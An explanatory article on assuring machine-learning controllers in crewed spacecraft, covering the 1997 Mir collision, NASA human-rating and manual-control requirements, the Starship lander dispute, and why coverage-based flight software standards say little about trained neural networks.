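# Assuring machine learning autonomy in crewed spacecraft and other systems where no human can take over in time

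## Why no human can step in, and what assurance means

The assurance of machine learning autonomy is the part of safety engineering concerned with whether software trained from data can be trusted to control a vehicle or device when no person can take over in time. *Assurance* means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system does what it should and avoids unacceptable harm. Space agencies such as NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) developed their assurance methods for software that people write as explicit rules. A trained program has no such rules for an inspector to read, which makes those methods harder to apply, and this matters most where the software has to act alone.

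### The collision at Mir

On 25 June 1997 an uncrewed Russian supply ship, Progress, struck the space station Mir, which had three people aboard. Vasili Tsibliyev, the station's commander, was steering the seven-tonne ship from inside Mir to test a remote-control docking system called TORU. The test plan left the ship's docking radar off because flight controllers suspected that it had spoiled the video picture in an earlier attempt. According to *Collision in Space*, an analysis of the human factors in the accident, the commander therefore had to judge speed only from the changing size and position of Mir on a television monitor.

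Tsibliyev took control when Progress was about 6 kilometres away and closing at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. At about 250 metres, roughly a minute before contact, he realised it was coming in too fast and braked continuously from then on. Progress still hit the station at about 3 metres per second and punctured the hull of one module. The crew had about 28 minutes before falling pressure would force them off the station, and they sealed the damaged module in 11.

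If the thrusters slowed the ship at a steady rate, then by these figures it needed more than 300 metres to stop, so the braking began too late. Simulations after the accident showed that several other manoeuvres would have avoided the collision, as would making no manoeuvre at all.

### The timing condition

A person is a usable safeguard against a hazard only if

detection time + communication time + decision time + action time < time the hazard needs to cause harm.

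The time on the right side of the condition starts when the hazard arises, even if no one has noticed it. Action time includes the machine's response, such as the seconds a thruster needs to slow the spacecraft. At Mir, manual control lasted about 16 minutes, and detection took about 15 of them. Meeting the condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because the person also needs a correct picture of the situation, the skill to respond and controls that work.

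NASA (2023) calls the right-hand side "time to effect" in its technical requirements for human rating, the certification that a space system is acceptably safe to carry people. During launch, the vehicle must watch for an impending catastrophic failure of the rocket and start an abort automatically, because the time to effect is too short for a manual one. The crew and the ground must also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system, but this adds protection only against failures slow enough for people to respond to.

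Designers can change either side of the inequality. Alarms shorten detection, and training shortens decision. A slower approach lengthens the time to harm. An American reference profile for docking limits the closing speed to 0.1% of the remaining distance per second, or 1 metre per second at a range of 1 kilometre. A ship that keeps to this limit is always at least 1,000 seconds from contact at its current speed. At 250 metres, the limit is 0.25 metres per second, about a twentieth of Progress's probable speed. *Collision in Space* calls the profile very conservative, and trained operators can handle faster approaches, but they have less time to respond.

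The same manual system worked in March 2026, when the crew had time to prepare. One of the two antennas that another Progress used for automated docking failed to deploy after launch, two days before arrival. NASA reported that cosmonauts on the International Space Station (ISS) used the time to set up TORU and train on it, and that the ship was to fly itself to within 200 metres before the handover. Sergey Kud-Sverchkov then docked it by hand, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026).

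### Too slow, too far away, or absent

A person aboard a vehicle may still be unable to take control. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times to order the student to recover. The instructor had detected the danger and chosen the right response, with almost no signal delay, but could act only through the unconscious student. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class this system as *runtime assurance*, which checks a controller's commands during operation and replaces or changes unsafe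 ones.

Controllers on Earth are usually awake and well informed, but distance delays their response. More than 80 specialists watch over a crewed mission at any moment, according to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023). If a controller reacts to telemetry, the command reaches the spacecraft at least one full signal round trip after the event, because the data must first travel to Earth. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated that the one-way delay for Mars peaks at about 22 minutes.

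| Location | Round-trip delay | Effect on help from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit (ISS) | Near zero | Controllers command the vehicle and can step in at once |
| Moon, Apollo missions | About 3 seconds | The crew must do the piloting |
| Moon, planned Artemis missions | 5 to 14 seconds | Controllers start to lose the ability to catch crew errors as they happen |
| Mars | Up to about 44 minutes | The crew must handle every urgent problem |
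| Mars, with the Sun in the way | No dependable link for two to three weeks | None |

The longer lunar delay for Artemis comes from the ground network, since light has no farther to travel than it did for Apollo. The right-hand column is partly conjecture because no crew has flown with delays above 3 seconds. Parisi and colleagues took real emergencies and worked out how they would have gone with a slower link.

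Apollo 13 is their best example for the Moon. After the spacecraft lost most of its power, controllers believed that one fuel cell had 18 minutes left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and transfer the navigation data to it, which normally took about 20 minutes by itself. Mission control shortened the procedure as it went, reading out steps while three astronauts asked questions and confirmed what they had heard. With a 14-second round-trip delay, thirty of these exchanges would have taken seven minutes longer, so a delay that is acceptable for a single command can make a conversation too slow.

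A cooling failure on the ISS in 2013 shows how a communication delay would affect a Mars crew. A pump shut down and around 30 alarms sounded. Flight controllers immediately began restarting the loop while colleagues decided which equipment to switch off. If signals took 20 minutes to travel each way, controllers would learn of the shutdown 20 minutes late, and their first advice would reach the crew after 40. Four astronauts would have to sort the alarms, restart the pump and protect the overheating systems by themselves. The actual repair on the ISS took a spacewalk and 12 days of round-the-clock work on the ground.

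In a laboratory study listed in Karasinski's (2025) NASA review of experiments, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when their messages arrived late. The data also weakly suggested that instant communication might have led to more incorrect repairs, but this possible benefit of delay helps little when a hazard develops quickly.

Sometimes no human can supervise an empty spacecraft at Mars. About every 26 months, the Sun passes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals. NASA JPL's *Mars in a Minute* explains that controllers of robotic missions send simple task lists before this *solar conjunction* and no commands during it, because a partly received command could confuse the spacecraft. A crewed mission cannot stand down like this, and all four reference missions that McBrayer and colleagues examined faced a disruption of 13 to 21 days. The crew would still have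 one another, but any vehicle they had left empty would have no human supervisor. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun could keep the link open, but it would add about five minutes of delay each way.

### Automated and autonomous

Engineers use *autonomous* to mean either without human control or without support from Earth, and mixing the two senses causes much confusion. In its human-rating requirements, NASA uses *automated* for the first sense, defined as automatic, as opposed to human, control of a system or operation. It uses *autonomous* for a space system's ability to operate "independent from any Earth-based systems", with no communication or real-time support from mission control, even if the crew does all the work.

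A spacecraft can therefore have one property without the other. Astronauts who land on the Moon by hand with a dead radio are operating autonomously, even if no part of the landing is automated. A cargo ship that steers itself towards targets sent from mission control is automated but not autonomous. NASA requires autonomous operation of every function whose loss would be catastrophic, which rules out dependence on Earth but does not require a computer to replace the crew. A separate requirement protects *manual control*, the crew's ability to bypass automation and fly the vehicle directly.

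In ordinary usage, an autonomous machine is one that runs without a human operator. Hobbs and colleagues use the word this way when they list a human operator and an autonomous controller as alternatives. NASA's news service did too when it announced that the Progress of March 2026 would arrive near the station "autonomously" and then switch to manual piloting. In the requirements, the word means a vehicle's ability to operate without support from controllers on Earth, for which *onboard autonomy* is a clearer name.

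### Control loops and trained controllers

A machine steers itself with a *control loop*. Sensors measure its state, such as position and speed. A controller compares the measurement with the goal and issues a command, actuators such as thrusters carry it out, and the next measurement shows what changed. The controller is a function *k* that turns the state *x* into a command *u* = *k*(*x*), and the physics of the vehicle determines the next state from *x* and *u*. Each command therefore affects the state from which the controller must choose the next one. Control without this feedback is *open-loop*. Tsibliyev's control was nearly open-loop when he could not see how fast Progress was moving.

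An engineer can write *k* by hand. A simple rule for docking might set the thrust in proportion to the difference between the target and measured speeds, and anyone who reads it can work out what it will do. In a *learned component*, *k* is usually a neural network, a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights, which no person chooses, determine the network's behaviour.

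*Training* is the process that sets the network's weights. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for spacecraft control, *reinforcement learning*. The network flies thousands to millions of simulated missions on a powerful computer on the ground. A reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Inference* is the later use of the finished network to turn a measurement into a command. It is quick enough for a small flight computer because the networks are small by the standards of modern AI, typically with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each. The connections between the hidden layers alone have between about a thousand and 1.3 million weights.

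In flight, a trained controller is typically static (its weights no longer change) and deterministic (identical observations produce identical commands). This helps with assurance because the network that engineers test on the ground is the same one that flies. But the controller can still behave unexpectedly, because a real flight will produce combinations of measurements that nobody tested. The 2026 paper lists unpredictable behaviour in novel situations among the main difficulties, along with the gap between simulation and reality.

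### Four words for trust

Four terms recur when engineers argue about whether to rely on such a controller, and people often confuse them. The definitions here follow Hobbs and colleagues (2021).

- **Verification** checks that a system meets its requirements.
- **Validation** checks that it meets the real need of the people who will use it.
- **Assurance** is justified confidence, resting on evidence from development, that it will work as intended despite uncertainty, hazards and threats.
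- **Certification** is a formal decision by an authority that it meets a set of criteria.

An imaginary docking controller must touch the port at no more than 0.1 metres per second whenever the radar supplies the range. It passes every test engineers can devise, so verification succeeds. Then an astronaut points out that the radar sometimes fails, and that the crew still needs a safe approach when it does. Validation has failed, and more tests against the old requirement will not help. The engineers rewrite the requirement, change the controller and test it again with sensor faults and the real thrusters. Assurance is the confidence that this evidence justifies, and it comes in degrees, whereas certification is a yes-or-no decision. NASA's Administrator certifies a crewed vehicle by signing a document that allows the programme to fly defined missions within set limits.

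An authority can formally approve a flight without the evidence that assurance requires. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights. NASA nevertheless accepted the thruster risk for the crewed test flight of 2024 without settling whether the thrusters could tolerate the heat around them, according to the investigation covered in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the ISS with two astronauts aboard, and it could not move forward until four of them were working again.

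Even with good evidence, it is very difficult to show definitively that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, as NASA concedes. NASA therefore requires crewed systems to have a way of limiting the damage if critical software misbehaves. The method depends on the phase of flight and on how long the misbehaviour would take to cause harm. A crew member can limit the damage only when there is enough time to act.

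## When the crew counts as a safeguard: human rating and manual control

NASA's human-rating rules treat astronauts as both a safeguard against accidents and a possible cause of them. A vehicle must let its crew take over from the software in most phases of flight. It must also survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even when another part of the system has already failed. NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's lunar lander gives its crew enough control. Their dispute raises the harder question of when taking over makes a flight safer.

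### What human rating certifies

Human rating covers a whole system flying a defined set of *reference missions*. For example, NASA certifies a rocket and its capsule together for the climb to orbit. If a propulsion module launches empty and later attaches to a crewed ship, the rules apply to the module but not to the rocket that launched it. As part of the decision, NASA sets limits on the probability of losing a crew, and engineers estimate that probability for each design. Because the estimates rest on assumptions, NASA does not accept them alone as proof of safety.

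NASA's human-rating rules are in three documents. The first, NPR 8705.2C, is a directive. In December 2023 NASA moved the directive's technical requirements, unchanged, to the standard NASA-STD-8719.29 because agency policy keeps such requirements out of directives. The third, HEOMD-003, governs crewed deep space systems that the directive does not cover. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out Revision B of HEOMD-003.

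| Document | Contents | Vehicles | Who grants certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR 8705.2C | Certification process | Include Orion, the Space Launch System rocket and their ground systems | NASA Administrator |
| NASA-STD-8719.29 | Technical requirements from the directive | Those the directive covers | NASA Administrator |
| HEOMD-003, Revision B | Process and technical requirements | Other systems for crews beyond low Earth orbit, such as lunar landers | NASA Associate Administrator |

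NASA expects to revise the 2023 standard. The agency deferred many comments from its own experts to a later version, which is meant to fit its Moon and Mars plans and its partnerships with companies. NASA's software engineering handbook cites only the first release.

Under HEOMD-003, human rating certifies a design. Before each mission, NASA separately certifies that the hardware is ready and that the flight will stay within the limits of the design certification. A programme has to repeat the human rating only if the system or its operation changes substantially, or if a test or flight reveals a gap in the earlier certification. Retraining a learned component could therefore require a new human rating if it changed the vehicle's behaviour enough.

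### What the crew must be able to do

Two layers of software usually steer a spacecraft. *Guidance* sets the path the vehicle should follow, and *flight control* selects which engines and thrusters to fire to follow it. For manual control, NASA requires at minimum that the crew can bypass guidance and command the flight control system directly. They must be able to fly any path, and point the vehicle in any direction, that the flight control system can achieve. The most robust arrangement gives them an independent flight control system, which would still work if the normal one failed.

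NASA states that limiting the crew to choices presented by the automated guidance "is not a valid implementation of manual control". A lander would fail this requirement if the astronauts could only use a touchscreen to pick one of three landing sites that the computer had found. It could pass if they had a hand controller that set the lander's tilt and rate of descent, even if a computer translated the controller's movements into engine commands.

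The 2023 standard makes an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, if engineers have determined that manual control would bring no benefit there. A rocket in the thick lower atmosphere must stay very close to its planned path or it may break up or overheat. A crew flying it manually could only follow the guidance system's commands, so manual control would add nothing. HEOMD-003 leaves the exception out of the requirement but repeats the explanation in a note. Neither document requires manual control when there is nothing to steer, as when a capsule hangs under passive parachutes.

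The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of flight mode, provided that the transition to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophe. A programme and its independent technical authorities decide how to apply this condition to each vehicle. The crew must be able to control other onboard systems where doing so is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. They do not need separate control of every component. For example, an astronaut could not operate each of the valves that feed an engine, but can move them all together with one throttle.

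Crews need good information to control a spacecraft well, so NASA requires engineers to check the displays, video and windows in a cockpit environment. It also requires the vehicle to be easy to fly. Pilots grade this on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, and a spacecraft with no failures in its flight controls must score 3 or better. NASA may accept a worse score if the manoeuvre itself is difficult or something has already broken.

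When an uncrewed ship approaches a crewed one, it is acceptable to give the crew only a few commands. They must be able to monitor the approaching ship's path and send it at least three commands: stop, continue and break away. At Mir in 1997, the commander had to fly the approaching cargo ship himself, which gave him much more opportunity to make a mistake.

NASA also regards onboard autonomy as a *hazard control*, a means of keeping a hazard from causing harm. For slow hazards, HEOMD-003 relaxes the requirement to operate without Earth when another crewed ship can take the astronauts home. For instance, if a lander's air supply began to fail over several days while it was docked to Orion, the crew could leave in Orion. Otherwise, the programme decides how far autonomy should go, aiming to make critical functions fully independent of outside control.

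### The dispute over Starship

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship vehicle to land astronauts on the Moon for Artemis, NASA's lunar programme. In March 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency, published a report on the lander contracts, IG-26-004. It found that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the lander meets the manual control requirement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The auditors added that NASA's tracking of this risk "indicates a worsening trend", which describes NASA's own rating of the problem rather than a measured failure rate.

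The dispute seems to be about what the requirement means. The audit, in a passage that ArcaMax reproduces, describes a disagreement over whether SpaceX is meeting the requirement's "intent". NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, a later summary, says the disagreement concerns the descent, when the crew must be able to override automated systems. None of these accounts gives SpaceX's reasons or describes its proposed controls, so an outsider cannot tell whether those controls are a menu or something closer to direct control.

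The dispute becomes harder to resolve after the critical design review, the milestone at which engineers settle the detailed design, because later changes are slow and costly. The auditors warned that if NASA and SpaceX have not found a solution by then, automation may become the only available way to land. They judged that SpaceX would then be more likely to request a waiver to keep to its schedule. Under HEOMD-003, the head of NASA's exploration directorate must endorse such a waiver. The agency's chiefs of safety, engineering and health must also agree, as must the director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on behalf of the crew.

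Blue Origin, which is building a second lander called Blue Moon, had not yet made its key decisions on manual control when the audit appeared.

NASA has waived the manual control requirement for SpaceX before, for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the ISS. But SpaceX had by then flown the cargo version of Dragon for years, and those flights were evidence that the automation worked. There will be much less evidence for the Starship lander. NASA requires a single uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, and SpaceX plans that test for late 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). At 95% confidence, one successful landing alone would rule out only a failure rate above 95%, while twenty successes in a row would rule out a rate above about 14%. Simulations and component tests add evidence, but the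 test lander will not weigh the same as the crewed one, so even the real landing will be a less exact rehearsal.

The auditors recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. NASA OIG's later summary describes the disagreement in the present tense. In October 2026 NASA's safety advisory panel said it would recommend re-examining the plans for Artemis IV, the first landing, partly because of the landers. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA would not choose between the two landers until testing made the choice obvious.

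### What a takeover has to achieve

The case for manual control assumes that when a dangerous fault occurs, the crew will notice it, have time to respond, still have working controls and instruments, and do better than the automation would. All four must be true for a takeover to save the flight. If each held 90% of the time when the ones before it held, the crew would save about 66% of the flights that the automation would have lost.

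A crew that can take over can also ruin a flight that was going well. Let *f* be the probability that the automation alone would lose the vehicle, *s* the share of those losses that the crew would prevent, and *e* the probability that the crew would cause a loss on a flight that the automation would have completed safely. Manual control lowers the total risk only if

*f* × *s* > (1 − *f*) × *e*.

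If the automation fails once in 100 flights and the crew recovers from 66% of those failures, manual control is worth having as long as the crew ruins fewer than about 1 in 150 of the flights that would otherwise have succeeded. If the automation fails once in 1,000 flights, the limit is about 1 in 1,500. These figures are only illustrative. The argument for manual control weakens as automation improves, because the crew has fewer failures to recover from and as many good flights to ruin. Engineers can reasonably estimate the failure rate, *f*, after years of cargo flights, but not for a lander that has touched down only once, and that uncertainty is a good reason to keep a human alternative.

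The Apollo landings are the best case for counting the crew as a safeguard. Crews used backup manual controls on all six, according to *The Mars Tax*, an opinion article in The Space Review that is critical of Starship and cites the audit. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong saw that the computer was taking the lander towards a crater surrounded by boulders, and flew on to smoother ground. He could see the danger through the window, which American Spacecraft's *Lunar Module* describes as a basic aid to manual control. He had time to act because the lander could slow its descent while the crew looked for a better site. The manual controls worked, and Armstrong could do better than the guidance system because it could not detect boulders.

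Even then, Armstrong had help from a computer. He set the lander's tilt and chose its rate of descent, and the computer adjusted the engine to hold that rate. NASA's present minimum allows this kind of arrangement, in which the crew takes over from the guidance system but still relies on the flight control system.

Astronauts controlled all six Apollo landings manually, so there are no automatic landings to show how often the automation would have crashed. Conditions will also be different for Artemis. The landing site is near the Moon's South Pole, where slopes are steep and the low Sun casts long shadows that may hide rocks from a pilot. Starship's cabin will be more than 100 feet above the ground, whereas the whole Apollo lander was 23 feet tall, so Starship's crew will probably depend more on cameras and displays. If the lander's sensors can find rocks in shadow, the automation may have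 better information about the ground than the crew.

### Noticing the fault and having time to respond

A crew easily notices an engine that stops, but a small error that grows is much harder to see. The commander at Mir took 15 minutes to recognise that the ship was moving too fast. NASA requires vehicles to detect faults in critical systems and alert the crew, but concedes that some faults will cause a catastrophe before anything can detect them. Learned components may make detection harder. If a trained controller flies an unusual path, the crew may not know whether the path is an efficient solution or a mistake, and they have no written rule to compare it with.

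A crew cannot use all the time available for a takeover, because a surprised person needs some of it to understand what is happening. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly normally, and the pilots had working controls and several minutes to respond, but they had to take over just when the instruments were confusing. Startled, they raised the nose until the wings lost their lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

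Startle should be a smaller problem on a lunar landing than on a long cruise, because both astronauts will be watching the descent closely and will have rehearsed it. Apollo crews took manual control on every landing, so the takeover was a practised part of the flight. An astronaut who expects the automation to finish the landing and must intervene only if it fails will be less ready to take over.

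Acceleration can incapacitate a pilot, as it did the F-16 student whose jet recovered by itself. This objection to relying on the crew is strongest during launch and the return through Earth's atmosphere, and weak for a lunar landing, where the accelerations are much gentler. NASA bases its exception for launch on the limits of the rocket, not those of the astronauts. But it does account for physical incapacity elsewhere in its rules, which require a capsule to keep its crew safe after landing in case they are physically unable to climb out.

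### Working controls and enough skill

Manual control helps only if the fault has not also disabled it. If the hand controller sends its signals through the computer that has failed, the crew loses control too. An independent flight control system avoids this but adds weight and complexity. No control system can help if the machinery itself fails, as five of Starliner's thrusters did near the ISS in 2024.

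Skills fade without practice, and reliable automation gives people few chances to practise. French investigators found that the Air France pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Starship astronauts may never acquire the skill to control the lander manually. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that delays could leave crews without the time or facilities to train properly on the lander's controls, and that this could raise the probability of losing the vehicle and crew during landing. *NASA’S Human Landing System* (Creech) describes plans for joint simulations with the companies and training on each lander. A manual control that nobody has practised using may satisfy the requirement but add more to *e* than to *s*.

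A crew can take over by aborting the descent instead of landing by hand. Deciding to abort takes much less piloting skill than finding a safe place to land. NASA also requires that a lander be able to abort and bring the crew back without help from Earth, and aims to make this possible at every point on the way down. But NASA does not require the companies to demonstrate the full ascent, return and docking before astronauts depend on them. NASA would have no way to rescue a crew stranded on the surface, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*.

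### Faults that nobody foresaw

Defenders of manual control can accept most of these objections and still want it, because people can respond to problems that the designers never imagined. Rule-based automation covers only situations that someone thought of, and a learned component has been exposed only to those in its training data. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a presentation to a flight-test safety group, similarly defines a pilot's intervention as action to mitigate a threat and preserve safety margins, including in "unforeseen situations".

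NASA rejects menus for the same reason. A menu contains only the options its designers expected the crew to need, so it is likely to fail in the same situations as the automation. Direct control lets the crew try actions the designers did not anticipate.

Apollo 13 is good evidence that people can improvise, but its crew had many specialists on the radio and more than three days to work out their return. A crew in the last seconds of a landing would have neither, and simulator training covers only the faults that instructors thought of. The argument therefore strongly supports manual control for slow or puzzling failures, and for hazards a person can recognise at a glance, such as a field of boulders. It gives little reason to expect a crew to recover from a sudden fault that leaves them a few seconds to act.

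Under HEOMD-003, engineers must account for this difference. When a programme asks to be excused from *failure tolerance*, the ability to keep working after a failure, reviewers want to know how long the hazard would take to cause harm and which crew actions the design relies on. If people would have too little time to detect the hazard and react, the design must be more robust. Bayt uses the term "blackout zones" for phases of flight in which a software failure shared by all the computers would leave too little time to prevent a catastrophe. To fly through one, a programme must justify the risk with evidence about how it developed and checked the software.

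## What flight software standards require, and why trained networks do not fit

NASA and its European counterparts have detailed standards for developing and checking flight software. The standards assume that engineers can read a program, connect each part to a purpose and choose tests accordingly. A trained network can pass some of the strictest checks almost automatically, so passing them shows very little.

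### How NASA and ECSS grade software

NASA (2022) sets out its software rules in directive NPR 7150.2. The current edition, revision D, expires in March 2027. NASA assigns each piece of software to one of six classes, based on factors such as its purpose and how much people rely on it. Class F is for business computing. In *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*, Tashakkor counted the requirements that apply to the other five classes.

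| Class | Software | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space systems | 101 |
| B | Robotic spacecraft and large research aircraft | 101 |
| C | Mission support, smaller aircraft and major test facilities | 93 |
| D | Basic science, engineering design and research | 65 |
| E | Design concepts and early prototypes | 12 |

Class A includes some software on the ground, such as the systems that send commands to a crewed spacecraft, but not the software in an astronaut's personal music player. The class can change as a project matures. A team that trains a docking controller just to explore the idea may be working in Class E, with 12 requirements. If a programme then decides to fly the network on a crewed spacecraft, the network moves to Class A and has to meet 101 requirements.

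Engineers decide separately whether software is *safety-critical*, using criteria in the directive's companion, NASA-STD-8739.8, *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022). Software is safety-critical if it could contribute to a hazard, helps to control or detect one, or limits the damage afterwards. Safety-critical software must start up in a known safe state, check its inputs and outputs, and reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. It must also respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent harm, and no single software action may set off a hazard. Each safety-critical component must stay within a complexity limit and meet a demanding test coverage requirement.

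In Europe, ESA, national space agencies and industry associations write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). *Space engineering* (2025), or ECSS-E-ST-40C, sets the rules for engineering software, and *Space product assurance* (2025), or ECSS-Q-ST-80C, covers assuring its quality. Both use four criticality categories, from A, where a failure would have the most serious consequences, to D. The category determines how much of the code the tests must exercise.

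| What the tests must cover | A | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement (a single instruction) | 100% | 100% | Agreed with the customer |
| Both outcomes of every decision | 100% | 100% | Agreed with the customer |
| The separate effect of each condition in a decision | 100% | Agreed with the customer | Agreed with the customer |

The bottom row is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). NASA requires 100% MC/DC for every safety-critical component, whatever its class, while ECSS requires 100% only for category A. A program that detects a moderately serious fault could therefore need 100% coverage at NASA but only a negotiated level on a European project.

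### From a requirement to a test

The docking controller in the earlier example must touch the port at no more than 0.1 metres per second. NASA requires engineers to record how this requirement relates to a hazard (a collision), a part of the design, the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which is known as *bidirectional traceability*. Engineers can follow these links forward from a requirement to confirm that someone implemented and tested it, or backward from a piece of code to see why it exists. Code that doesn't link back to a requirement may do something nobody asked for.

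Coverage measurements are a check on these links. After the tests, a tool reports which code never ran, and NASA lists four possible explanations:

- Nobody wrote down a requirement for something the code needs to do.
- The requirement exists but nobody wrote a test for it.
- The code serves no purpose.
- The code is there for another configuration of the system.

The project manager has to act on whichever explanation is true. Coverage is therefore useful mostly for exposing gaps, and a score of 100% does not prove the software is correct.

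The complexity limit makes full coverage easier. *Cyclomatic complexity* counts the independent paths through a component, which for simple code is the number of two-way branches plus one. NASA limits safety-critical components to a complexity of 15, which allows 14 such branches in simple code. Exceeding the limit requires a review and a waiver.

NASA also requires *independent verification and validation* for projects in its top category and some others. Its definition of independence has three conditions: the reviewers did not help develop the system, they choose what to examine and can report what they find without the developers' approval, and the developers do not control their budget. Reviewers cannot examine every aspect of a project's software, so they concentrate on the parts where a fault is most likely or would do the most damage.

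All this evidence applies to one version of the software. Engineers put the code under *configuration management* before they test it, so that they know which version produced each result and who may change the code. After a change, they run *regression tests* to check that parts which worked before still work. They also control the tools, since a different compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can change what runs on the spacecraft. For category A software, ECSS also requires 100% coverage of the machine instructions if engineers cannot trace them back to the source code.

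### A worked example of MC/DC

MC/DC is useful where a decision combines several true-or-false conditions. Imagine that a cargo ship must break off its approach to a space station if

(*fast* AND *near*) OR *abort*

is true. Here *fast* means that the closing speed is above a limit, *near* means that the range is under 250 metres, and *abort* means that the crew has pressed the abort button. The three conditions have eight possible combinations. For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests that differ in that condition alone and lead to different decisions. Four tests are enough.

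| Test | *fast* | *near* | *abort* | Break off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed, so they show that speed can change the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for range, and tests 3 and 4 for the button.

Two tests, such as test 1 and one in which all three conditions are false, are enough to cover both outcomes of the decision. If the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the software would still pass both tests. It would fail tests 2 and 3, because the ship would break off when it was near but moving at a safe speed, and when it was moving fast but far away.

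A decision with *n* separate conditions can usually reach full MC/DC with *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. But MC/DC measures only how well tests cover the code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten about range, the decision would be *fast* OR *abort*, and three tests could cover it completely, even if the ship was within 250 metres in all of them. To find the mistake, engineers need a test derived from the requirement rather than the code.

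### A network that one test covers

Now consider a tiny network that controls a ship's brakes. Its only input, *x*, is how much too fast the ship is closing, in tenths of a metre per second. The braking should equal *x* if the ship is too fast and zero if it is not. The network has four hidden units, each of which passes on its sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise. If [*z*] stands for *z* when *z* is positive and for zero when it is not, the network computes

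braking = [*x*] − 5[*x* − 4] + 10[*x* − 5] − 5[*x* − 6].

The program that runs the network is a short loop that computes each unit's sum, checks whether the sum is positive, and adds the weighted result to the total. Its cyclomatic complexity is 3, far below NASA's limit.

Engineers test it with *x* = 2. The first unit's sum is positive and the other three are negative, so the check is true for some units and false for others. The loop runs and then ends. This single test exercises every statement and both outcomes of every decision. Because each decision has only one condition, the test also achieves 100% MC/DC. The braking is 2, which is correct.

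A stricter examiner could require each of the four units to be tested both on and off. Two tests would do this, and both give correct answers. With *x* = −1 all the units are off and the braking is 0, and with *x* = 8 they are all on and the braking is 8.

But at *x* = 5, when the ship is closing half a metre per second too fast, the network does not brake at all, although its braking is correct up to *x* = 4 and from *x* = 6 upwards. None of the three tests was between 4 and 6, and full coverage gave the engineers no reason to look there.

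Coverage does not check arithmetic, so it would also miss the same bad numbers in a formula written by a person. But in conventional flight software much of the behaviour is in the branches, and an engineer had a reason for each number, whereas nearly all of a network's behaviour is in its weights. The same loop would run a good controller or a dangerous one, so covering the loop cannot distinguish them.

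Engineers could still check this network completely. Its output is a series of straight lines that meet at *x* = 0, 4, 5 and 6, so testing those points and one point beyond each end would reveal its output for every input. This does not work for larger networks. The smallest spacecraft controllers that Hobbs and colleagues describe as typical have two hidden layers of 32 units. If those units switch on and off in the same way, they can form up to 2<sup>64</sup> patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Many of these patterns can never occur, but far too many remain to test one at a time, so engineers look to statistics and mathematical proof for evidence.

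### Where the assumptions fail

Coverage is one example of a wider mismatch. The standards depend on four assumptions about software, all of which are doubtful for learned components. They are also doubtful for large conventional programs, though usually less so.

NASA wants software requirements to be complete, consistent and individually checkable. Engineers can write such requirements for much of a docking controller's job by setting limits on speed, angle and fuel, but not for a network that finds boulders in camera images, because nobody can define a boulder in terms of pixel brightness. They have to use thousands of labelled pictures instead of a definition. The written requirement then becomes a statistic, such as finding 99% of the boulders in a set of test images. Meeting it is useful evidence only if those images resemble the real landing site.

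Conventional software projects also get requirements wrong, and NASA blames poor requirements for the software industry's top problems. But programmers often notice a gap when they have to write code for a case the requirements omit, and they can ask what the code should do. A training algorithm fills the gap with whatever behaviour scores well, possibly without anyone noticing.

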